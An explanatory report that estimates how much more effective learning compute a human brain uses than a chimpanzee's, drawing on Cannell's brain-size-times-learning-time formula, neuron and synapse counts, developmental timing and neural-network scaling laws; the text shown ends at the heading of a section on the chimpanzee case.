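# How large is the effective compute gap between chimpanzee and human learning?

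## What effective compute means when the learner is a brain

The effective compute gap between chimpanzees and humans is a rough measure of how much more learning a human does than a chimpanzee. "Compute" is the AI field's word for the amount of calculation a task takes. When a company trains a neural network, it feeds the network data, adjusts it slightly after each batch, and can count the calculations at the end. Young chimpanzees and humans also take in experience for years, and their brains change as they do. The gap is how many times larger the human's upbringing would be than the chimpanzee's if both were counted as training runs.

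The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and human childhood lasts longer, so the ratio of human to chimpanzee effective compute is presumably well above one. Little else is settled. A participant in a 2025 forum dispute put the ratio at between ten and a hundred, and an estimate from brain size and learning time comes to about ten. Some writers on AI care about the number because the two species differ so much in what they can do. If the species differ by only a modest multiple in effective compute, a modest multiple might also make AI systems much more capable, and better software could supply it without new chips.

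### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. People often confuse the two, and a comment under the LessWrong post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* warns about this. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. A factor of two is about 0.3 OOMs, a factor of three is about 0.5, and a gap of 1.5 OOMs is a factor of about 32. When factors are multiplied, their OOMs are added.

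Raw compute is the number of operations a learner performs. Effective compute adjusts that number for how well the learner uses those operations. Suppose a network reaches a certain score after 1e20 FLOP (a one followed by twenty zeros), and a new training method then reaches the same score with half as many. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, would call the new method twice as good. A developer who adopts it and still uses 1e20 FLOP gets a network that would have needed 2e20 FLOP under the old method. Raw compute has stayed the same, but effective compute has doubled. Training efficiency, meaning how little compute a learner needs to reach a given level of ability, has doubled too. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a similar definition from the research institute Epoch: the increase in scale that would match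 a given performance "absent innovation". The example assumes that the method saves the same proportion of compute at 2e20 FLOP as at 1e20, which is not always true.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.6 OOMs. A factor of 22 came from needing fewer passes through the training images, and a factor of two from using less compute per pass. A learner can therefore be more efficient by learning more from each experience or by using less computation on each one, and a human could in principle outdo a chimpanzee in either way.

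### A figure for the brain

Nobody can read an operation count off a brain. The usual substitute is to multiply a guess at operations per second by the number of seconds spent learning. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, take 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain and 30 years of learning, which is about 1e9 seconds:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

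The same figure appears in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), and it has become something of a default. Davidson and Houlden use it as a benchmark for AI. They imagine a system that took 1e28 FLOP to train and does as much useful work per operation as a human expert. That is ten thousand times more compute than the expert's upbringing took, so the system's training efficiency would be 4 orders of magnitude lower.

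The sum covers one lifetime and leaves out evolution. One objection is that evolution was the real training run, so a baby is born with most of the training already done. The reply in the LessWrong comment on FLOP/s is that the genome is more like the code of a machine-learning program, and that training happens after birth. On that view, evolution affects how well the brain learns but adds nothing to the number of operations it performs.

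The guess of 1e15 FLOP/s comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. His preferred method starts from the brain's roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so the synapses together carry 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed.

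These are budgets for a computer that would do what the brain does, not counts of anything happening in the tissue. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares making these estimates to looking at an old steel bridge and guessing how many bricks a new bridge would take. Some number of bricks would surely be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is". The term "raw compute" is similarly loose when applied to a brain.

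Multiplying Carlsmith's range by 1e9 seconds gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for a human upbringing. Most of this 4-OOM uncertainty cancels in the ratio between two similar brains, which matters because the gap in question may be only one or two OOMs. If modelling a signal across a synapse takes 100 FLOP instead of 1, the human and chimpanzee totals both rise a hundredfold and their ratio doesn't change. The ratio still depends on how many more synapses the human has, whether synapses in both brains carry signals at the same rate, and how long each animal learns. This cancellation is an inference from how Carlsmith builds his estimate, not a claim he makes.

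It also depends on the two brains processing information in the same way. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that they do, and that human intelligence came from a quantitative increase in the brain's general capacity to process information. They note, however, that most theories of human uniqueness point to specific capacities or biases instead. If human neurons did a kind of calculation that chimpanzee neurons don't, the compute per signal would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

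The choice of when learning stops also affects the ratio. Ending human learning at 20 instead of 30 lowers the human total from 1e24 to about 6e23 FLOP, a small change for such a rough estimate. But it changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5, or nearly 0.2 OOMs, unless chimpanzee learning is also assumed to end proportionately earlier. Hernandez and Brown had the same problem with AlexNet, which had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

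### The gap as a sum of four terms

Effective compute is a product of several things, so its logarithm is a sum. Writing each ratio as human over chimpanzee:

gap = log₁₀(brain capacity) + log₁₀(learning time) + log₁₀(efficiency of the learning process) + log₁₀(quality of the data)

Brain capacity is the number of operations a brain can perform per second. If it grows in proportion to brain size, a brain three times as large adds about 0.5 OOMs. Learning time is the number of seconds over which the animal learns. Multiplying the two gives raw compute. Efficiency covers whatever lets one brain learn more than another from the same experience with the same number of operations, such as better wiring or a better rule for changing synapses. Data quality covers differences in the experience itself. For example, an hour with a good teacher may teach as much as many hours of watching and guessing.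 When Davidson and Houlden ask how AI could improve on human learning, they similarly list better data separately from better learning algorithms.

The published estimates differ mainly in which of these terms they include, so two people who agree on every fact about chimpanzees can still give figures an OOM apart. The tenfold estimate is based almost entirely on brain capacity and learning time, with a small allowance for architecture. Counting language and culture as part of the training data can make the total much larger. The remark about one to two OOMs gives no breakdown, so we can't tell which terms it includes.

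Adding the terms also assumes that they are independent, which can be false for neural networks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a series of improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute (1.3 OOMs), but a network with all the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction (0.9 OOMs). Brains could behave the same way, or the combined effect could be larger than the sum, for instance if a larger brain makes better use of good teaching. Nobody has data on this, so the total would be somewhat uncertain even if all four terms were carefully estimated.

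### Two directions of comparison

Effective compute is always measured relative to a fixed learning method and a level of ability, so there are two natural ways to compare two species. We can ask how much more compute a chimpanzee-like learner would need to reach human ability, or how much less a human-like learner would need to reach only chimpanzee ability. These upward and downward questions are different, though they have the same answer in the example of the method that halves the compute.

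For real learning methods, the size of the effective compute gap can depend on the performance level at which it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older design of language network, with the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the training budgets of 2017, they put the figure at about 77. The gap widens because the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The same two designs are therefore 0.9, 1.5 or 1.9 OOMs apart depending on where they are compared, and that variation alone covers nearly the whole "one to two OOMs" range. The networks in these experiments were small, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the LSTM's deficit, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the pattern.

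The pattern is not universal. When the same researchers removed four post-2017 refinements from a modern transformer, the loss of efficiency was about the same at every size they tried. How much the upward and downward answers differ therefore depends largely on how the two species differ. If a human brain is a chimpanzee brain with more tissue and some refinements, the two answers should be close. If it learns in a way that becomes more advantageous with scale, as the transformer does, the upward answer will be larger. Davidson and Houlden expect a similar asymmetry in the limits of AI software. They suspect there is much less room to cut the compute needed for a fixed ability than to raise ability at a fixed compute, because some amounts of compute are too small to train a capable system at all.

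The downward comparison is also easier to make. Hernandez and Brown could train a modern network until it matched AlexNet and then stop. The upward comparison would have meant enlarging AlexNet until it matched the modern network, which may take too much compute to try. For such cases they suggest extrapolating from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a network's error from its size, data and compute.

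Scaling laws show why the upward question may have no finite answer. The one that Ho and colleagues start from is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the network's error, N is its size, D is the amount of data, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain on that kind of data even with unlimited network size and unlimited data. In an invented example, if E is 1.0 and the size and data terms are each 0.5, the total error is 2.0. Making the network larger shrinks the size term towards zero, so the error approaches 1.5 and cannot reach a target of 1.4 however large the network gets.

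If applied to apes, which Ho and colleagues do not do, the formula suggests that a chimpanzee with an enormous brain and an ordinary chimpanzee upbringing might never reach human ability. A longer life would give it more data, but not the right kind if a learner needs experience of language and the animal grows up among others who have none. The economic model *GATE* (2025) comes with a related caution that effective compute does not distinguish between achieving an existing ability more efficiently and gaining a new one. Anyone who thinks language is out of reach for a chimpanzee-like learner at any scale has to answer the upward question with "infinitely many times", but can still give a modest answer to the downward one.

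Both directions of the comparison use a living chimpanzee as the lower point, and chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of the two species lived roughly six to seven million years ago, and the chimpanzee line has been evolving for as long as ours has. The gap is therefore not the same as the improvement that evolution made on the way to humans, which might be larger or smaller depending on how well the common ancestor learned, and no one can test that. Treating the gap as a record of what evolution achieved in the human line means using the chimpanzee as a stand-in for that ancestor.

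## Cannell's estimate from brain size and learning time

The tenfold estimate comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on online forums. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of a brain or an artificial neural network depends mostly on how much computation it performs while learning. His formula is:

P = C × T

Cannell's formula is P = C × T, where C is the number of operations in one step of computation and T is the number of steps the learner goes through. Ability rises with P. For a brain, Cannell takes C to be roughly the number of synapses, so a brain with twice as many synapses and a childhood twice as long has four times the P. P is raw compute, so the formula covers brain capacity and learning time but not efficiency or data quality.

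Cannell limits the claim to learners with flexible and efficient designs. He describes P as a constraint on ability, so a learner with a large P can still perform poorly. He built the model to forecast AI, not to compare humans with apes, and it led him to a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

### The table and the missing chimpanzee

Cannell supported the formula with a table of brains and AI systems. For the cat, he started from a count of about 1.2 billion neurons, assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, let each synapse operate 100 times per second, and stopped the clock at maturity, after about 2e7 seconds (eight months):

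1.2e9 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 100 per second × 2e7 s ≈ 2e21 operations

The other animals follow the same pattern.

| Brain | Synapses | Learning time (seconds) | P (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1e4 | 1e5 | 1e11 |
| Honey bee | 1e9 | 1e6 | 1e17 |
| Lizard | 1e10 | 1e7 | 1e19 |
| Cat | 1.2e12 | 2e7 | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e12 | 1e8 | 2e22 |
| Human | 2e14 | 1e9 | 1e25 |

Cannell thinks human synapses carry signals about once per second on average, which makes roughly 1e14 operations per second. For the human entry, he takes the extra step of treating this as equivalent to perhaps 1e16 FLOP/s in today's artificial networks, which compute every connection at every step, even those carrying no signal. Over 1e9 seconds this gives 1e25 FLOP, ten times the 1e24 that Davidson and Houlden use for a human upbringing. The whole difference comes from the assumed speed of the brain, and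 it would cancel out in a comparison with a chimpanzee.

The same table places AlexNet at 5e17, between the honey bee and the lizard, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3e23, between the raven and the human. Cannell sees a clear trend towards more general abilities as P rises. But the table spans 14 orders of magnitude, and he puts the uncertainty of each brain's entry at roughly one order of magnitude. Errors of that size can leave a worm, a cat and a human in the correct order, but they are as large as the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He also judged most of the ability rankings himself.

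Some readers disputed those rankings. Cannell's table lists VPT, an OpenAI system that learned to play Minecraft, at 5e22 operations. That is about 25 times the cat's total, yet one reader rated VPT well below a cat. Another pointed out that Google's language model PaLM had used 2.6e24 FLOP, about a quarter of Cannell's human figure, and seemed far below human level. Cannell replied that the model predicts only a noisy correlation, and that general intelligence also needs the right architecture, training environment and objectives. If so, the formula should work best for comparing learners that are alike in those respects. Humans and chimpanzees are more alike than cats and VPT, at least in architecture.

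The table has no entry for chimpanzees, however. Its only other primate entry is the owl monkey's visual cortex. Cannell scaled this down from the human brain, using about 1% of the capacity, a tenth of the time to maturity, and a tenth of the brain. The same scaling for a chimpanzee, with a third of the capacity and half the learning time, would give 1e25 ÷ 6, or about 1.7e24.

Applying Cannell's method for the cat to a chimpanzee gives a different answer. The human brain has 86 billion neurons on average, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. If a chimpanzee has a third as many, about 29 billion, and matures at 12, its entry would be about 1.1e24, and the human entry in the table would be nine times larger. But for the human entry, Cannell assumed about 2,300 synapses per neuron instead of the cat's 1,000, and counted about 30 years instead of stopping at maturity.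 Recalculating the human entry with 1,000 synapses per neuron and maturity at 18 lowers it to about 4.9e24, and the ratio falls from 9 to 4.5. Cannell did none of these chimpanzee calculations, and the ages of 12 and 18 are round numbers chosen for illustration. The calculations show that treating the two species differently can double the apparent gap.

### The tenfold figure

Cannell compared human and chimpanzee brains in a later forum exchange about whether brains larger than ours would gain new abilities. He wrote that the human brain uses "perhaps 10x the net effective training compute", and listed a factor of three for size, a factor of two for neoteny, and "a bit" for changes in architecture. Neoteny is the persistence of juvenile traits into later life, which Cannell said extends the training of the brain's higher regions.

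The factors of three for brain size and two for learning time multiply to six, so the "bit" for architecture must be a factor of about 1.7 for the total to reach ten. In orders of magnitude, size contributes 0.48, learning time 0.30 and architecture 0.22. Cannell does not derive any of these factors in his comment, and his "perhaps" suggests that he meant the total as a rough guess.

A few lines later, Cannell writes that chimpanzees train on about 1e8 seconds of data and humans on 1e9, a ratio of ten instead of two. Combined with a brain three times as large, this would raise his tenfold estimate to thirtyfold, or fiftyfold if the allowance for architecture is kept. He did not multiply the brain-size and time ratios himself. He gave the time figures to introduce his argument that human data also contains the compressed experience of earlier generations.

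The smaller ratio is easier to defend, because 1e8 seconds is just over three years and a chimpanzee has not finished learning at that age. Cannell may have rounded to the nearest power of ten. Ten years is about 3.2e8 seconds, almost exactly halfway between 1e8 and 1e9 on a logarithmic scale, so a small change in the assumed length of a chimpanzee's youth determines whether the figure rounds to 1e8 or 1e9. Rounding matters little in a table that spans 14 orders of magnitude, but it can triple the ratio between two ape species.

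### How much larger the human brain is

Brain mass supports Cannell's factor of three. Isler and van Schaik (2014), in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, put the human brain at about three times the size of a great ape's. They also report that overall brain size predicts how well primate species do on various cognitive tests, which is some reason to use it as a measure of capacity. But mass includes fibres, blood vessels and supporting cells, so it measures a brain's computing capacity only indirectly.

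Counting neurons gives a smaller ratio. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the neuroscientist who directed *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (2016), gave 16 billion neurons for the human cerebral cortex and 6 to 7 billion for the chimpanzee's. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer and handles much of perception, planning and language. *The elephant brain in numbers* cites an estimate of 8 billion for the chimpanzee. The human-to-chimpanzee ratio is 2.7 if the chimpanzee has 6 billion and 2.0 if it has 8 billion.

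Researchers estimated the figure of 8 billion by applying the relation between brain size and neuron number in other primates. Direct counts of chimpanzee neurons come from very few animals. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports about 675 million neurons in the primary visual cortex of one chimpanzee. The three methods gave similar results, so the number is probably sound for that region of that animal. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner and colleagues, 2016) reports cell and neuron numbers for 742 locations across a single chimpanzee's neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex in primates.

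One animal may not be typical. *The uniqueness of the human brain* summarises three human studies, which found average cortical neuron counts of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, and in each study some individuals had about twice as many neurons as others. The ratio of human to chimpanzee neurons ranges from 1.3 (lowest human average, highest chimpanzee figure) to 3.5 (highest human average, lowest chimpanzee figure). That is a spread of more than 0.4 OOMs, before accounting for learning time. It probably exaggerates the real uncertainty, because counts made with different methods may not be comparable, but quoting the ratio to two digits would still be misleading.

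Whole-brain neuron counts add little, because neither estimate for the chimpanzee is independent evidence. The 29 billion in the reconstruction above is based on the assumption that neuron number is proportional to brain mass, so the resulting ratio of three is just the ratio of brain masses. If the chimpanzee cortex instead holds 19% of the brain's neurons, as the human cortex does, six to eight billion cortical neurons would imply a total of 32 to 42 billion. The ratio would then be 2.0 to 2.7, the same as for the cortex alone.

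Synapses matter more than neurons here because Cannell's C is a count of synapses. Sherwood, Miller and colleagues measured synapse density in visual areas of the cortex in a range of primates (*Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*, 2020). Synapse density varied by only 1.9-fold between species and did not change significantly with brain mass. Larger brains had a lower density of neurons, and therefore more synapses per neuron. Humans had the most synapses per neuron, though generally no more than their brain size would predict.

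If synapses are packed about equally densely in both species, the number of cortical synapses should follow the volume of the cortex instead of the number of neurons. That brings the ratio back to about three, or perhaps slightly higher, because the cortex makes up a larger share of the brain in mammals with larger brains. Neuron counts would then understate the difference in capacity. With twice the neurons and three times the synapses, a human would have 1.5 times as many synapses per neuron as a chimpanzee. The inference depends on visual areas being representative of the rest of the cortex, and the 1.9-fold variation between species means the answer could differ for any particular pair.

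These findings are also evidence against the fixed 1,000 synapses per neuron in Cannell's cat and raven entries. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives about 8,000 synapses for one common type of cortical neuron in mice, and cites estimates three to four times higher for humans. UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice* describes another group's opposite finding, that primate neurons in the visual cortex had fewer synapses than those of mice. The two results may concern different cells and regions, but they make it hard to trust any single number of synapses per neuron across distant species. For humans and chimpanzees, the comparison within primates by Sherwood and colleagues is more useful.

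The size factor also assumes that a human synapse and a chimpanzee synapse do the same amount of work. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* provides some indirect support, reporting that the average size of excitatory synapses (those that make the receiving neuron more likely to fire) stays roughly constant across species. Individual synapses can differ in size by a factor of about 30 within one area of one animal's cortex, but that variation should average out over trillions of them. Synapses of the same size could still receive signals at different rates. If human synapses were active half as often as chimpanzee synapses, the ratio of operations per second would fall from 3 to 1.5.

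### How much longer humans learn

Learning time is harder to define, because brains don't stop learning at any particular age. Counting only the years before adulthood, with round ages of 12 for chimpanzees and 18 for humans, gives a factor of 1.5. Counting all the years until death should give about the same factor. *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history* (Hawkes and Finlay, 2018) discusses a regularity in which age at maturity multiplied by the adult death rate is about the same in humans and great apes. A species that matures 1.5 times as late should therefore also have an average adult life about 1.5 times as long.

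Brain maturation suggests a larger factor. One of its slowest parts is myelination, in which fatty sheaths form around nerve fibres and speed up their signals. *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* reports that myelination continues into the third decade of life and beyond in humans, and into the period of sexual maturity (ages four to six) in chimpanzees. If myelination ends at about 25 in humans and 5 in chimpanzees, the factor is 5.

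The chimpanzee figure in that comparison is doubtful. Four to six years seems early for a great ape to reach sexual maturity, and *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* claims instead that chimpanzee myelination stops long before puberty. If myelination does last into puberty, and puberty comes at around ten, the factor falls to 2.5. Myelination is also a poor proxy for learning, since an animal can keep learning after its nerves are fully myelinated.

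Synaptic pruning is more closely related to learning. A young brain grows excess synapses and then removes many of them, partly in response to experience. Researchers often track this by counting spines, the small bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses sit. *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells* reports that spine density in the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, peaks at about age three and that pruning continues into the twenties. *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* links the period of surplus spines to the time when neurons are most plastic, or open to change.

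The years of childhood are not equally valuable for learning, although P = C × T counts every second the same. If the most plastic period is much longer in humans, age at adulthood understates the human advantage. But not everything in the brain takes longer to develop in a longer-lived species. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* found that synapse density in the visual cortex peaked at about the same absolute age, roughly 75 days in the primates and 105 in the mice. Mice live far shorter lives than primates, so the timing of early synapse growth does not seem to scale with lifespan.

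The behavioural evidence is also mixed. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* reports that chimpanzees learn to sit, stand, walk and climb sooner than humans, but that fine motor control and social behaviour seem to develop at a similar pace in both species. For fine motor and social skills, the time factor in early life may therefore be close to one.

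Cannell's factor of two could be a fair average of all this. He applies neoteny to the brain's "higher modules", which implies that learning time is extended less, or not at all, in other regions. For example, if half of the brain's synapses trained for as long as a chimpanzee's and the other half for three times as long, the average would be two, though this split is hypothetical and no one has measured the real one.

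Size and time are also less independent than the formula suggests. Hawkes and Finlay compared the timing of 271 events in the development of mammalian brains, such as the birth of particular types of neuron. The events come in nearly the same order in every species, but larger brains take longer to complete them, from about 30 days in a mouse to about 1,000 in a human. On their account, humans take exactly as long to develop as a brain of human size requires. Isler and van Schaik suggest that longer development may also follow from a longer life, without any special selection for it.

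The arithmetic still works if size and time have a common cause, because a larger brain that trains for longer performs more operations. But Cannell's formula multiplies adult capacity by the whole learning period, as if the animal had all its synapses from birth. This error cancels out of the ratio only if both brains follow the same relative growth curve. *Developmental trajectory of the corpus callosum from infancy to the juvenile stage* compared brain scans of chimpanzees and humans and found that the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain grew more steeply in human infants. It also cites earlier work in which the human cerebrum as a whole grew faster. The growth curves therefore differ somewhat, though probably not by enough to change the answer by a factor of two.

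### What the inputs give

The table below multiplies the size and time factors, without adjusting for efficiency or better data. The size factor of three and the time factors of two and ten are Cannell's, and the products are this report's own calculations.

| Size factor | Time factor | Ratio | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (cortical neurons, 16 against 8 billion) | 1.5 (adulthood at 18 against 12) | 3 | 0.5 |
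| 2.7 (cortical neurons, 16 against 6 billion) | 1.5 (adulthood at 18 against 12) | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 (brain mass or synapses) | 1.5 (adulthood at 18 against 12) | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 (brain mass or synapses) | 2 (Cannell's factor for neoteny) | 6 | 0.8 |
| 3 (brain mass or synapses) | 5 (myelination until 25 against 5) | 15 | 1.2 |
| 3 (brain mass or synapses) | 10 (Cannell's 1e9 against 1e8 seconds) | 30 | 1.5 |

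The choice of time factor matters most. For a human brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's, the ratio ranges from 4.5 to 30 depending on when learning stops. If learning stops at adulthood, counting synapses instead of neurons raises the ratio only from 3 to 4.5.

Synapse count is a better guide to capacity than neuron count, so a size factor of about three is the best of the options. The last row is right only if chimpanzees finish learning at age three, which is hard to believe. Using a size factor of three and excluding that row leaves a ratio of roughly 4.5 to 15, or 0.7 to 1.2 OOMs. Cannell's factors for size and time give 6, near the lower end of this range, and he adds something for architecture to reach a total of ten, which is also within it.

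These inputs don't produce a gap of two orders of magnitude (100 times), the top of the range mentioned in the 2025 dispute. To reach it, humans would need a further advantage of about 7 to 22 times from more efficient learning or better data.

### Elephants and pilot whales

If ability follows P, an animal with a larger brain than ours and a long life should be at least as capable as we are. Cannell considers two candidates. The elephant brain has about three times as many neurons as the human brain, and elephants mature slowly. They use tools and have complex social lives, but have not developed anything like human technology.

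Cannell replies that most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, rather than in the cortex. Most of these cerebellar neurons are tiny cells with only a handful of synapses each. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant's cortex, which is about a third of the human number. The paper notes that this count is also below the estimates for great apes and above those for macaques and baboons. It speculates that this may explain why elephants and great apes share abilities such as cooperation and recognising themselves in a mirror.

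This is a good reply if neurons are the right thing to count, but it is less convincing for synapses. An elephant's cortex is larger than a human's, and its neurons are less densely packed. Sherwood and colleagues found that larger primate brains also have sparser neurons, but make up for it with more synapses on each one. If elephant brains do the same, an elephant could have as many cortical synapses as a human, or more. Their study covered only primates, so this is only a possibility. Cannell can avoid the elephant problem by counting neurons, but that lowers the human advantage over chimpanzees to between 2.0 and 2.7. Keeping the factor of three requires counting synapses, and the elephant could then still be a problem.

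The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is a harder case for Cannell's model. He gives it 37 billion cortical neurons against 15 billion for humans, and accepts that it may have more synapses in total. The neuron count may be wrong. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants, and 12 to 16 billion for humans. If pilot whales fall within that lower range, they are consistent with the model as long as the comparison is by neurons.

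If the figure of 37 billion is right, Cannell has three replies. Pilot whales reach sexual maturity about 50% faster than humans, so they have less time to train. They live in the open ocean, which he thinks offers much less to learn from than land and little opportunity to use tools. And a large brain uses a relatively small share of such a large animal's energy, so evolution could produce one even if it brought little benefit.

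The whale would have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a human. Even if maturing "50% faster" means that it trains for only half as long, its P would still be about 1.2 times the human figure, assuming equal numbers of synapses per neuron. The brain's low energy use might explain how it evolved, but not why so much computation would produce so little technology. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the whale's surroundings, which P = C × T leaves out. Cannell's tenfold figure also omits the large difference between what a young chimpanzee can learn from in a forest and what a child can learn from among talking adults.

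## An estimate from the scaling laws of neural networks

Scaling laws give a second way to estimate the gap. They describe when an artificial neural network is so large for the data it learns from that making it larger barely helps. Cannell's formula doesn't account for this effect, because it treats brain size and learning time as interchangeable, so a brain three times as large counts for as much as a childhood three times as long.

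### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network tunes as it learns. Each model read between 5 and 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and learned to predict the next one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The formula is the one that Ho and colleagues start from:

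L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The equation is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after a model the researchers built to test their conclusions.

E is the loss that remains even with unlimited size and data. It is above zero for text because even someone with complete knowledge of English can't be sure which word a writer will choose next. The size term, A/N^α, and the data term, B/D^β, add up to the reducible loss, the part that more size and data can remove.

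Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, using ten times as many parameters reduces the size term to 46% of its original value, and using ten times as much data reduces the data term to 52%.

These coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart, and refitted the formula to 240 of them. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. The original fitting procedure had stopped before reaching the best answer, and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. The new coefficients are uncertain too, especially B, which has a standard error of about 1,300.

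### Compute-optimal training

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The same compute can therefore train a large network on little data or a small one on a lot, and a compute-optimal run uses the split that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a network three times as large should get three times as much data, which takes nine times the compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. By their exponents, tripling the network's size would take only about 4.5 times the compute.

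DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used about the same compute, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The original coefficients implied a ratio of about 70, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives around 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratio also holds despite discrepancies of up to 15% in the reported parameter counts.

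If this rule applied to apes, a human brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's would learn from three times as much data, and the gap would be ninefold, or 0.95 OOMs, close to Cannell's tenfold estimate. But the rule describes learners that have a good balance of size and data, and by at least one way of counting, brains are far from that balance.

### A brain with too little data

Davidson and Houlden apply the formula to the human brain. They treat its roughly 1e14 synapses as parameters and assume it takes in one data point per second for 30 years, or about 1e9 data points. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses, whereas the rule of thumb is 20 data points per synapse. Collecting that many at one per second would take over 60 million years.

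With the 2024 coefficients, the brain's size term is 0.007 and its data term is 1.064, so more than 99% of its reducible loss comes from a shortage of data. A much smaller network with somewhat more data could reach the same loss with far less compute. Davidson and Houlden first estimated the reduction from a chart as more than 5 OOMs, then report that code by Tamay Besiroglu gave 4.5 OOMs.

Redoing the calculation with the refit gives a similar answer. The cheapest network with a reducible loss of 1.07 has about 2.9e8 parameters and sees about 7e9 data points:

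6 × 2.9e8 × 7e9 ≈ 1.2e19 FLOP

The same rule gives 6e23 FLOP for the brain, so the saving is about 4.7 OOMs. The unrounded 2022 coefficients give 4.5, which matches Besiroglu's result. Davidson and Houlden count this as one of several ways software might improve on human learning, but they warn that the best balance for a brain could be completely different.

The warning is needed because, read literally, the calculation implies that a network about 600 times smaller than GPT-3 would have the same loss as a human brain. This suggests that constants fitted to text don't describe brains. It doesn't imply equal ability, because loss on a stream of human experience isn't comparable with loss on text. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of their analysis on another collection of web text and on computer code. They expected a similar trade-off for other kinds of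 data but did not test it.

The brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the largest network in the recovered Chinchilla data has 1.6e10 parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. The brain's number of data points is within the range, but its ratio of data points to synapses is not. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula did badly on the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and left those runs out of their main fit. The brain's ratio is 40,000 times lower than 0.4.

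Even if the formula holds for brains, the imbalance may still be adaptive. A compute-optimal run minimises the total number of calculations, whereas an animal's fitness depends on the energy its brain uses and the years it takes to reach reproductive age. The lower-compute network above would need 7e9 data points, which would take more than 220 years at one per second. An animal with a shorter life might do better with a large brain that learns quickly from little experience. AI developers also depart from the optimum, usually in the opposite direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

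### The chimpanzee case

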